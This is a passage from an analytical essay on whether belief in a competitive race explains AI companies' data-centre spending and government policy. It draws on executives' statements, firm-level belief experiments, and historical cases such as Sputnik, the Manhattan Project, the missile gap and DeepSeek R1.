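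Zuckerberg went further in September 2025, telling an interviewer that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He explains in Fortune (2025) that the danger is building too slowly if superintelligence is possible. He also thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, according to Molla, in *Zuckerberg*. Meta has no large cloud business to absorb unwanted capacity, so the argument that capacity can be reused is weaker for Meta than for Google. Zuckerberg appears to have been willing to accept a very large loss to avoid being late. This fits belief in a race better than ordinary caution about capacity, although he had also seen how such announcements affected Meta's shares.

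Executives made similar statements in 2026. Porat said in October that "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). She may have meant too late to beat a competitor, but a data centre takes a year or two to build, so even a monopolist would have to start early. In the same month, Amazon's executives called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might have been more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when it presented its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Executives who warn politicians about losing to China evidently prefer to talk to shareholders about revenue, but shareholders would want to hear about revenue whatever the executives' motives were.

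Amodei is the most useful case because he believes in a race and still worries about spending too much. In December 2025 he said that competition between companies, and the need to compete with "authoritarian adversaries", created "a lot of pressure to push things". Two months later an interviewer asked him why Anthropic did not spend more aggressively. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his answer. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, and that trend might have justified buying $1 trillion of computing a year. But if Anthropic bought that much and its revenue came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He preferred to risk turning customers away, and accused unnamed competitors of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

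The business explanation would predict the difference between Pichai and Amodei. Pichai, who has a rich parent company and other uses for his data centres, thinks underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting. Amodei, who could lose his whole company, is more careful, although he talks more about authoritarian rivals. His belief in a race clearly did not by itself determine how much he spent, but it may have raised the amount, since he also said that Anthropic was buying about as much computing as the biggest players.

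### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Falling share prices help test some of these explanations, because they make capital more expensive and remove the reward for announcing big plans. Companies that were spending mainly because capital was cheap or because investors rewarded big plans should have cut back when their shares fell. Executives who believed that the winner would take everything should have kept spending for as long as their companies could afford it. But so should executives with full order books, and managers who copy their peers would have done whatever their peers did. Only a rise in spending while both share prices and orders were falling would have been strong evidence of belief in a race.

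The first warning came in the last week of July, when large investors sold technology shares at an unprecedented pace. Subhani (2026) describes in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* how they increasingly wanted evidence that heavy spending would produce profits. Prices had recovered by mid-August. Fitzgerald's figures show what the companies planned to spend in 2026 before and after this episode, in billions of dollars:

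| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

In October, Amazon and Google kept their spending plans, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plan, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected its spending to "increase significantly".

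Investors reacted badly. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its results and Meta's shares fell about 10 percent, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). By the end of October, fears about AI spending had helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. On 5 November the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web.

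Meta's shares had jumped a year earlier when it promised to spend more, but investors now reacted badly to the same promise. Meta had raised its minimum planned spending after a summer of shareholder complaints, so a desire to please investors is not enough to explain its spending. However, the companies gave their October figures before the worst of the fall in share prices, and they normally give their next ones in January. The October plans show that executives would ignore a brief scare among investors, but it is too early to know how they will respond if it lasts.

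Cloud revenue was also growing quickly at the time, so the companies had a business reason to keep building that was unrelated to any rival. What happened that autumn is therefore stronger evidence against cheap capital or investor approval as the explanation for the largest companies' spending than it is evidence for a race.

Long contracts make the result harder to interpret. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, some of them for electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of costs for other companies' data centres and power equipment. A company that planned to spend $200 billion next year and had already signed contracts for $180 billion of it could cut only 10 percent without breaking a contract, even if its chief executive lost all faith in AI.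 An outsider might then conclude that little had changed.

The same is true of Anthropic's $895 billion. If the commitments run for several years, they are well short of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had ruled out in February. They are still about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The company will probably keep spending heavily whatever its leaders come to believe about their rivals, but the contracts are evidence of what those leaders believed when they signed them.

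The cheap-capital explanation fits the spending of neoclouds much better. These smaller cloud companies rent out AI chips and depend heavily on outside finance. According to *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence cut their forecast of neoclouds' capital spending up to 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, while cutting their forecasts for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by only 2 percent. The analysts blamed high interest rates, weaker credit markets, and trouble getting permits and building on time. They also expected tighter political control of data centres after the November elections.

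These are analysts' forecasts, not the companies' plans, and even under the lower forecasts, combined spending by neoclouds and large cloud companies would grow by about 40 percent in 2027. But the analysts cut their forecasts most for the companies that rely most on outside funding. Sam Altman had said in September that he was worried about new neoclouds without the revenue or buyers to support their plans, but not about OpenAI's own plans.

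## What happens when beliefs about a rival change

The fall in AI shares made it more expensive for companies to invest, but executives learned little from it about their rivals. A more direct test would change what leaders believe about a rival without changing their costs, customers or voters. Economists have done this with ordinary European companies by telling a random selection of them how many of their competitors use AI. Researchers can't run the same experiment on presidents or legislators, so they look for information shocks, meaning news that changes what leaders believe about a rival and that did not result from the leaders' own earlier plans.

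### Italian firms and their competitors

Every year the Bank of Italy surveys companies with at least 20 employees. For *The Innovation Race* (2025), Cullen, Faia and colleagues added an experiment to that year's survey, and 3,079 firms answered the main questions. The respondent is typically the owner or chief executive in a small firm and the head of finance in a larger one.

Each firm first reported whether it used robots, predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data) or generative AI (which produces text, images or code). It then guessed what share of firms of roughly the same size in its industry used any of these. The researchers told half the firms the figure from the previous year's survey. Finally, all the firms predicted the share for 2027 and said which technologies they planned to use by then.

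Among firms that never saw the correct figure, 93 percent underestimated how many of their competitors were adopting the technologies, and the average error was about 25 percentage points. The wording may explain some of this gap, because the firms guessed how many competitors *were using* them, while the survey figure also counted those that had planned to start by the end of 2024.

The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected would use the technologies by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 percent, and the share of firms planning to use robots themselves from 37.6 to 44.3 percent. If the information had no effect on robot plans, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Plans for AI changed little, rising 2.1 points for predictive AI and falling 0.2 points for generative AI.

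Firms only partly believed the number they heard. On average, they gave it about a quarter of the weight in their new estimate and their old guess three-quarters. Cullen and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of the belief itself. Suppose two firms both expect 20 percent of their competitors to have the technologies, and one hears the true figure and raises its estimate to 30 percent. If informed firms like this one are 7 percentage points more likely to plan for robots than uninformed firms that started with the same estimate, each one-point increase in the estimate raises that likelihood by 0.7 points. Averaging such comparisons across firms whose initial errors differed in size, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.704 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way.

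That calculation depends on each firm's original guess, but 95 percent of the firms could change their guesses after seeing the answer. Some evidently did, so the researchers had to reconstruct the original guesses from the firms' other characteristics. The 6.7-point result doesn't have this problem because it only compares two random groups.

A bigger concern is that firms may not have thought seriously about their competitors before the survey. Uninformed firms expected 19 percent of similar firms to use any of the three technologies by 2027, yet 52 percent planned to use generative AI themselves. It is very unlikely that both figures are right. A statistic may easily sway a manager who has barely considered the matter, but it would be less likely to surprise the head of an AI company, who follows competitors' releases every week.

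The managers also reported their plans without having to buy any robots, so their answers fall short of decisions in the sense used here. Some may have exaggerated their plans to avoid looking backward to the central bank. Cullen and colleagues reply that such managers would have exaggerated their plans for AI as well, and they did not.

### Domestic and foreign competitors

The follow-up study, *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), covered only AI. It used a late-2025 survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, and analysed answers from 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. The respondents were senior executives, though more than half of their firms had fewer than 15 employees.

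This time firms guessed what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. On average, their guesses were 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for Germany, France and Italy. Half of the firms then learned both true figures. Afterwards, every firm predicted how many of these competitors would invest in AI over the next twelve months and said what percentage of its own investment would go to AI.

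Some of the figures were more reliable than others because they were based on more firms. The researchers calculated the figures separately for 96 groups of firms, defined by country, sector and size. The average group had 56 firms, but the smallest had only three.

Firms that heard the figures planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment to AI, while the others planned 8.3 percent. The table shows these plans alongside the Italian results.

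| Plan | Uninformed firms | Informed firms | Effect of each extra point of expected domestic competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: use robots | 37.6% | 44.3% | 0.704 |
| Italy: use predictive AI | 48.1% | 50.2% | 0.020 (not significant) |
| Italy: use generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | 0.066 (not significant) |
| EU: share of investment going to AI | 8.3% | 10.1% | 0.570 |

The last column mixes two units. For Italy, it shows how much each point of belief changed the *chance* that a firm planned to use robots. For the EU study, it shows the change in the *share of the budget* going to AI, which is a much larger response than the similar numbers suggest. A firm that expected the share of its domestic competitors investing to be ten percentage points higher would devote another 5.7 percent of its budget to AI, about two-thirds more than the average uninformed firm. The estimate has a margin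 of error of about 0.33 either way, and the statistical test of whether the information changed beliefs enough to support the estimate only slightly exceeded the usual minimum.

Beliefs about foreign competitors had no detectable effect on planned AI investment. The estimate was −0.224 for each point, with a margin of error from about −0.53 to just above zero, so Baumann and colleagues could rule out a foreign effect as large as the domestic one. The information raised expectations by 4.3 points for domestic competitors and 3.3 points for foreign ones. Combined with the two estimated effects, this implies an increase of about 1.7 points in planned AI investment (4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224), close to the 1.8 that the researchers observed.

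This is limited evidence on whether a chief executive who talks about China is really worrying about a domestic competitor. Most of the firms in the survey were small, and the average one exported only 17 percent of what it sold. A Portuguese builder, for example, has little reason to care what German builders do. Firms that exported more than the median didn't respond to the foreign figure either, but many of them may still have sold mainly at home. For German, French and Italian firms, the "foreign" group also included their own country, so the survey didn't fully separate domestic from foreign competitors. The result may not carry over to OpenAI and DeepSeek, which compete for users all over the world and whose governments regard each other as adversaries.

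### Why the two studies differ on AI

Cullen and colleagues found no effect on whether firms in the Italian survey would use AI, while Baumann and colleagues found a strong effect on how much firms in the EU survey would invest in it. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether a firm planned any AI investment, the estimate was 0.544 but too uncertain to be statistically significant. The Italian estimates were close to zero, with margins of error of almost 0.5. Neither study found a clear effect on whether firms would use or invest in AI at all, and the results are compatible with each other.

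In the EU study, the share of firms planning to invest in AI also had little room to rise, since about three-quarters of uninformed firms already planned to invest something. Information about competitors could still lead such a firm to invest more, for example 12 percent of its budget instead of 8.

The Italian firms also received vaguer information, because they were told what share of competitors used robots *or* AI but not which of the two. A machine-tool maker told that 60 percent of its competitors used "robotics and/or AI" could reasonably have assumed this meant robots and left its AI plans unchanged. Cullen and colleagues offer another explanation, that firms felt more urgency to match competitors' robots because they already used robots extensively but were mostly still experimenting with AI. Timing might also matter, because the EU survey took place more than half a year later,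 when AI was more capable and more common. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered most.

### Fear of falling behind or learning that it works

Economists use the term strategic complementarity for situations in which an action benefits one party more when others take it too. Both experiments suggest that firms' technology plans work this way, but there are several possible reasons. A firm that hears its competitors are buying robots may fear losing customers to them. It may also conclude that robots are worth the money, since similar firms have tried them. Only the fear of losing customers resembles belief in a race, because a firm that is learning from others' choices would draw the same lesson from a company it will never compete with. Managers may also copy their peers to avoid being wrong alone, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, and neither experiment isolates that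 motive.

Both teams tried to separate fear from learning by comparing types of market. They reasoned that fear should matter more where many firms share the market, because a monopolist has no competitors to fear but can still learn from firms elsewhere. In Italy the effect was larger in markets that a few firms dominated (0.734, against 0.567 elsewhere), but in the EU study it was larger in markets with many competitors (0.803, against 0.418). The estimates are too imprecise for either difference to mean much.

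The reasoning behind the comparison is also doubtful. A monopolist has no competitor to fear, but a firm in a market of two may watch its competitor more anxiously than a firm in a market of two hundred would watch its competitors. In several of the patent-race models, close rivals try hardest. If fear works this way, the Italian pattern would support fear as an explanation, and the few frontier AI companies would feel it strongly.

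The weak response to foreign competitors has at least two possible explanations. Firms in the same country compete more closely, and their experience with AI is also a better guide to what will work because they have similar customers, laws and workers.

A German experiment is somewhat more informative because it gave the two kinds of information to different firms. In *Firms' AI Adoption*, registered in May 2024, Menkhoff (2024) planned to tell one group about recent studies in which generative AI raised productivity, and another how many firms in its own industry used AI. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that firms became more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity after the treatments. When the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions, the firm was also more likely to have adopted AI a year later. Adoption is better evidence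 than a stated plan, and this result suggests that what people with power believe about a technology can change what their organisations do.

News about competitors also led firms already using AI to cut their prices. This looks like rivalry, since a firm that learns its competitors have the same cost-saving tool can expect them to undercut it. Firms not yet using AI became more optimistic about their own business, though fear of falling behind should have made them more pessimistic. They seem to have taken the news mainly as a sign that AI could help them too, or that their industry was doing well.

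The three experiments give good evidence that people who run firms change their plans when their beliefs about competitors change, but much weaker evidence that fear is the reason. These firms also weren't racing in the full sense, because a company that buys its robots in 2028 instead of 2027 loses a year of savings but still gets the robots.

### Soviet growth and the American Congress

Researchers can't randomly choose which members of a legislature receive information about a rival, but during the Cold War the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Congress nearly random surprises about the Soviet economy. From the 1950s until the early 1990s, the CIA forecast Soviet economic growth and each year published an estimate of actual growth. If it had forecast 5 percent and later reported 6, members of Congress learned that their rival was stronger than they had thought.

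Wheaton (2022), in *External Threat, Polarization, and Legislative Efficacy*, used these gaps to study how American politicians responded. This has an advantage over comparing tense years with calm ones, because Soviet growth could beat the forecast for reasons unrelated to American politics, such as a good harvest. Wheaton related each year's surprise to what Congress and the president did the following year, controlling for world economic growth. As a check, he repeated the analysis with official Soviet figures, comparing planned growth with the growth Moscow later announced.

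| Outcome in the following year | Change for each point of surprise, CIA figures | Change for each point of surprise, Soviet figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bills passed | +13.5 | +13.2 |
| Bills introduced | +300 (not significant) | +55 (not significant) |
| Executive orders | −0.7 (not significant) | +3.6 |
| Legislators' support for the president, score | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.6 (not significant) |

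When the Soviet economy grew one percentage point faster than the CIA had forecast, Congress went on to pass 13 or 14 more laws, in a period when it typically passed a few hundred a year. Legislators also introduced about 58 more defence bills and passed about four more of them. Introducing a bill takes little effort and can be little more than a claim about the race, whereas passing one requires Congress to make a decision.

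The evidence that presidents responded to these surprises is much weaker than the paper's summary implies. According to the summary, presidents issued more executive orders after a positive surprise. That is true of surprises in the Soviet figures. For surprises in the CIA's figures, which American officials were most likely to trust, the estimate is slightly negative and not significant, and there was no detectable change in defence orders either. Wheaton also finds that legislators voted with the president more often, but that result depends on total Soviet growth and disappears when he uses only the unexpected part.

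About two-thirds of the extra laws had nothing to do with defence. Wheaton thinks a stronger rival made legislators cooperate more on everything. Soviet power gave politicians little direct reason to pass more laws on subjects such as farming or public lands, so if Wheaton is right, the belief in a rival worked partly by changing how members of Congress treated each other. But something unrelated to the Soviet Union may also have made certain years productive.

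One possible explanation is that Soviet growth slowed between the 1950s and the 1980s, while Congress also passed fewer laws in the later decades. Two quantities that both decline will appear connected even if neither affects the other. Using growth surprises instead of total growth should reduce this problem, but Wheaton does not adjust for a time trend. The CIA analysis also has only 33 yearly observations, so a few unusual years, such as those of the Great Society programmes in the mid-1960s, could affect the result considerably.

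The study is also about economic strength. A rival whose farms and steelworks do unexpectedly well can afford a larger army, but it is no closer to a particular invention. Members of Congress might respond more strongly to a technological surprise because it seems to impose a deadline, or less strongly because fewer of them understand it.

Wheaton's paper is still best treated as a draft. *An Enemy's Economic Success Sparked U.S. Congressional Cooperation*, a summary in his university's UCLA Anderson Review, cites the 2022 version and repeats the claim about executive orders. It also says that legislators introduced fewer non-defence bills after such surprises, but Wheaton's estimates were positive and not statistically significant.

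The more recent *Us And Them* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a rival's strength unites people by itself. In its survey experiments, vivid foreign threats alone did not make Americans less divided. The paper argues that people rally when the danger is vivid and leaders of both parties agree about it. If so, the effect of a surprise abroad depends partly on how politicians choose to respond, and the two most famous technological surprises support this.

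### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two months later the American attempt to launch one failed on live television. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) treat the Soviet launch as the shock that led to the creation of NASA in 1958 and eventually to the race to the Moon.

Sputnik shocked President Dwight Eisenhower less than it shocked most Americans. Kantor and Whalley point out that his government had intelligence that a launch was imminent. He told reporters that the satellite itself did not worry him. He also knew more about Soviet missiles than he could reveal, which mattered later in the dispute over the supposed missile gap. In January 1958 he warned that the Soviet Union was waging "total cold war", but his policies were more restrained than that phrase suggested. He proposed NASA as a civilian agency and gave military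 space research to a separate body in the Defense Department. The historian Walter McDougall, whom Kantor and Whalley quote, wrote that Eisenhower wanted the country to be "a leader, not *the* leader" in space and did not commit it to an all-out race.

Congress had less information and more to gain from alarm. Democrats controlled both houses, and Lyndon Johnson, their leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the country's missile and satellite programmes in November 1957. An aide had told him the issue could ruin the Republicans and make him president. Johnson may also have been sincerely worried, but the advice shows how quickly a rival's success can become useful in domestic politics.

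Sputnik affected the two main laws of 1958 differently. Congress probably would not have created NASA that summer without it, since hardly anyone in power had been asking for a civilian space agency a year before. But the sponsors of the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages, had wanted federal money for education for years and had met stiff resistance. After Sputnik, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested that they present an education bill as a defence bill, and it passed. The belief in a race helped them win votes they would otherwise have lost.

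Much larger sums came later under John F. Kennedy, who in May 1961 proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from $744 million that year to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 percent of federal spending. Kennedy had faced two embarrassments in April, when the Soviet Union put the first human in orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed. But he had also inherited three and a half years of news about Soviet successes in space, to which Eisenhower had responded by spending much less. The effect of a rival's success on a decision evidently depends a great deal on who makes the decision.

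Where NASA spent its money gives some evidence about its motives. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports to identify the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 for places and industries that already specialised in them. NASA's contract spending grew more in those places. This fits a programme that was trying to beat a rival, because an agency that was mainly handing out favours would have had less reason to choose places with relevant expertise. But the most capable firms were probably also good at lobbying, and NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, preferred private contractors partly because the work would strengthen the aerospace industry.

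NASA's share of the federal budget had fallen to 1.9 percent by 1970, the year after the first Moon landing, and from 1975 it stayed at or below 1 percent. One might expect a purely political programme with contractors across the country to have kept more of its money. But spending had peaked three years before the landing, when much of the expensive development was done, so the fall does not show that officials cut funding only because they had won the race.

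### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 27 January David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had held back American companies regardless of whether China would hold back its own.

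R1 cannot have caused that decision. Republicans had already promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform, six months before R1 was released. They wrote that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and did not mention China in that passage. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning system in November 2024 and released another model in December, but both came after the promise. Without DeepSeek's models, Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order the same day. Sacks used the news to justify a decision that others had already made for different reasons.

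Sacks's remark is not evidence that competition with China led to the revocation, although someone who read only that week's headlines could easily have thought so. A late justification can still be sound, and Sacks may have sincerely thought that R1 strengthened the case. R1 may also have made the decision harder to reverse. The same caution applies to Stargate, the plan for $500 billion of data centres that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House on 21 January, because a plan of that size could not have been arranged in the one day after R1's release.

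R1 clearly caused some smaller decisions. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state employees' devices before the end of January, and would not have done so if the app had remained unknown. The state's stated concern was that China could obtain Americans' data, not that it would lose a race.

Export controls on chips are a better test, because the arguments about them depend on what China can do. Both supporters and opponents of the controls cited R1 as evidence. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls and Washington banned in 2023. Supporters could say that DeepSeek had succeeded because the early rules were too loose, while opponents could say that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently.

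Few of the people who made these arguments had changed their minds. Amodei published an essay at the end of January arguing that R1 made export controls more important, but he had called for tighter controls in a newspaper article two weeks before its release. Nvidia had attacked the Biden administration's last set of chip rules a week before the release and continued to oppose controls afterwards. The leaders of the House committee on China, who asked the White House within days to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, were already among the strongest supporters of restrictions. All of them treated R1 as further evidence for what they already believed, but it was weak evidence because each side could explain it without changing its position.

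In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in effect stopped them, and it later reversed this policy. DeepSeek's R1 may have contributed to the licence requirement, because the H20 is well suited to running models that reason at length, and members of Congress had cited DeepSeek when they asked for the restriction. But Biden's officials had considered such a step before R1 existed, a trade war with China was under way, and the government told Nvidia that it was concerned about Chinese supercomputers.

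In July the administration allowed the sales again. DeepSeek had not become weaker, so news about the rival's strength cannot explain both decisions. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Sacks's argument for the sales was still about winning the race. He wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips and argued against leaving the market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

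## Whether leaders believe their own race claims

Hardly anyone who cited R1 had changed position because of it, so the episode is poor evidence on whether these people believed in a race. Historians of earlier races have better evidence because they can read what leaders told each other in private. Leaders who talked about a race only to get money or votes should have talked differently among themselves. Historians can also check whether leaders slowed down after learning that their rival was far behind or had never been racing, as they should have if they had been hurrying because of the rival.

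Both tests can mislead. People often come to believe what it suits them to say, and their private letters will then match their speeches. A programme can also take on new purposes after its original one is gone. The atomic bomb and the missile gap are well-documented cases. A lawsuit that went to trial in 2026 has made it possible to examine some of OpenAI's early records in the same way.

### The race against a German bomb

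Physicists who had fled Europe, including Leo Szilard in the United States and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, urged their new governments to work on an atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. In June 1942, as the Americans were moving from research to production, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime science. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs were expected to be ready.

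The memo was secret, so Compton was not trying to sway the public, but he was still asking for money from the man who controlled it. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about Germany and simply assumed German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues. Wellerstein considers the fear genuine but also self-serving, because Compton wanted his own project to go faster.

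That same month the German government decided against a full bomb programme. Its advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the government needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gives this as an example in *Are you really in a race?* of a race in which only one side was competing.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic weapon work was making no real progress. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher and could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says British scientists reached this conclusion earlier, in the summer of 1943, but made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what the British did tell them. In January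 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final. The Germans reportedly had enough uranium, and their scientists had taken an early interest.

Groves had a reasonable point, because failing to find a secret project is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose he had initially put the chance of a German bomb project at 50 percent, and that British agents would have missed a real one 20 percent of the time. Their failure to find one should have lowered his estimate only to about 17 percent, which is still high when the danger is an atomic bomb on London.

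Much better evidence arrived in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, had inspected documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. If his team would have missed a real project 5 percent of the time, Groves's 17 percent should have fallen to about 1 percent. Groves still did not accept the conclusion until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their material in the spring of 1945. His caution can explain why he did not stop the American bomb project before then, but not why it continued after Germany surrendered in May.

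Officials had already changed how they described the race in private as the intelligence changed. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that the country *had been* in a serious race with Germany early in the effort. He still needed their support, so if he had been using the race purely as a tool, he would probably have kept the present tense. Stimson therefore passes the first test fairly well, but the project fails the second because it did not slow down.

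*Always the Target*, published by IEER, an American research institute that studies nuclear policy, dates the apparent rejection of Germany as the first target for the atomic bomb to May 1943, when most Americans on the project still feared a German bomb. The committee in charge preferred to hit the Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than the Japanese would. Fear of the German programme was therefore one reason for planning to use the bomb against Japan instead. David Hawkins, the official historian of the Los Alamos laboratory, said the scientists there did not know about this discussion.

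Groves later testified that Stimson had ordered him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, an order that did not depend on whether Germany was building one. Officials also had to justify the project's cost. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser to President Roosevelt, privately warned the president that spending was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring relentless investigation.

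### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be" when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He left on Christmas Eve.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published in 1985, also explains why colleagues with similar motives stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right, and wanted to wait for the test before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone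 else decide what happened to their work.

This is one man's memory forty years later, and he had been forbidden to discuss his reasons with colleagues when he left. His departure was also more complicated than it sounds. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with them about foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to become British. His wife was trapped in Poland. He also waited eight months after the dinner in March 1944 where, he said, Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb. Rotblat said in a 1998 interview that he could not be sure until the end of the year that the Germans had not found a shortcut, which is much the same reason Groves gave.

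Some of those who stayed may not have known the race was over. Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, says in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure so that the scientists would keep working. If so, Groves thought that belief in the race still motivated some of them. But Germany's surrender was public, and almost everyone kept working after it.

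Belief in a race can therefore be essential to starting a programme but nearly irrelevant to continuing it. In 1942 the bomb was expensive and might not have worked, and fear of Germany was a powerful argument for trying to build it. Belfield thinks the United States would not have made such an effort without scientists who believed in the race, and that they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The first claim is plausible, but nobody can verify the estimate of a decade. By 1944 losing that belief would have had almost no effect, because the project had factories, more than 100,000 workers, a new enemy to target and officials who would have to justify the spending.

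### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, and Americans began to fear a "missile gap". With enough ICBMs, the Soviet Union might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. American intelligence agencies issued joint estimates of the Soviet ICBM force.

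| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |

The true number in 1961 appears to have been four, all at Plesetsk, while the United States had about 40. Belfield takes these figures from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND at the time.

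Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Soviet Union kept foreigners out of most of the country, and the CIA had few agents there. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Bird and Bird both had long careers at the CIA, which published their history, so they had some reason to be kind to the analysts. But the estimates fell as the evidence improved, as we would expect if the mistakes were honest. Some of the fall came before the first spy satellite returned any film, because analysts had shifted from estimating what Soviet factories *could* build to estimating what the government probably *would* build.

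The August 1960 estimate is harder to explain as honest error. The Air Force, which was to operate America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figure, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. They were all interpreting much the same evidence, so their disagreements would probably not have lined up with their budgets if budgets had played no part. Bird and Bird themselves list "biased analysis" among the causes of the gap, and write that as the evidence improved, every agency except the Air Force joined the consensus. Yet the Navy's low figure suited the Navy's interests just as well, and it was much nearer the truth.

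Politicians gained too, above all John F. Kennedy, who warned the Senate of a missile gap in 1958 and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In July 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles briefed him. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles recorded that he had referred him to the Defense Department. The estimate of Soviet missiles issued the following week ranged from 50 to 200. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he could not say so publicly without revealing how he knew.

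Nobody seems to have told Kennedy plainly that the gap was false. He could truthfully have told voters that the experts disagreed and that their estimates were falling, but he kept warning about the gap. The historian Christopher Preble, who wrote a book about Kennedy and the missile gap, stresses that the issue was useful to him because it let him attack a famous general as weak on defence and appealed to places that had lost defence jobs. Jonathan Renshon's 2009 article treats the gap as a case of biased overestimation. Both accounts could be true without anyone having lied. In 1963 Kennedy asked his staff to find out how the government had come to believe in the gap. This suggests that he had not made it up, although he may have been looking for somebody to blame.

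### What happened when the gap closed

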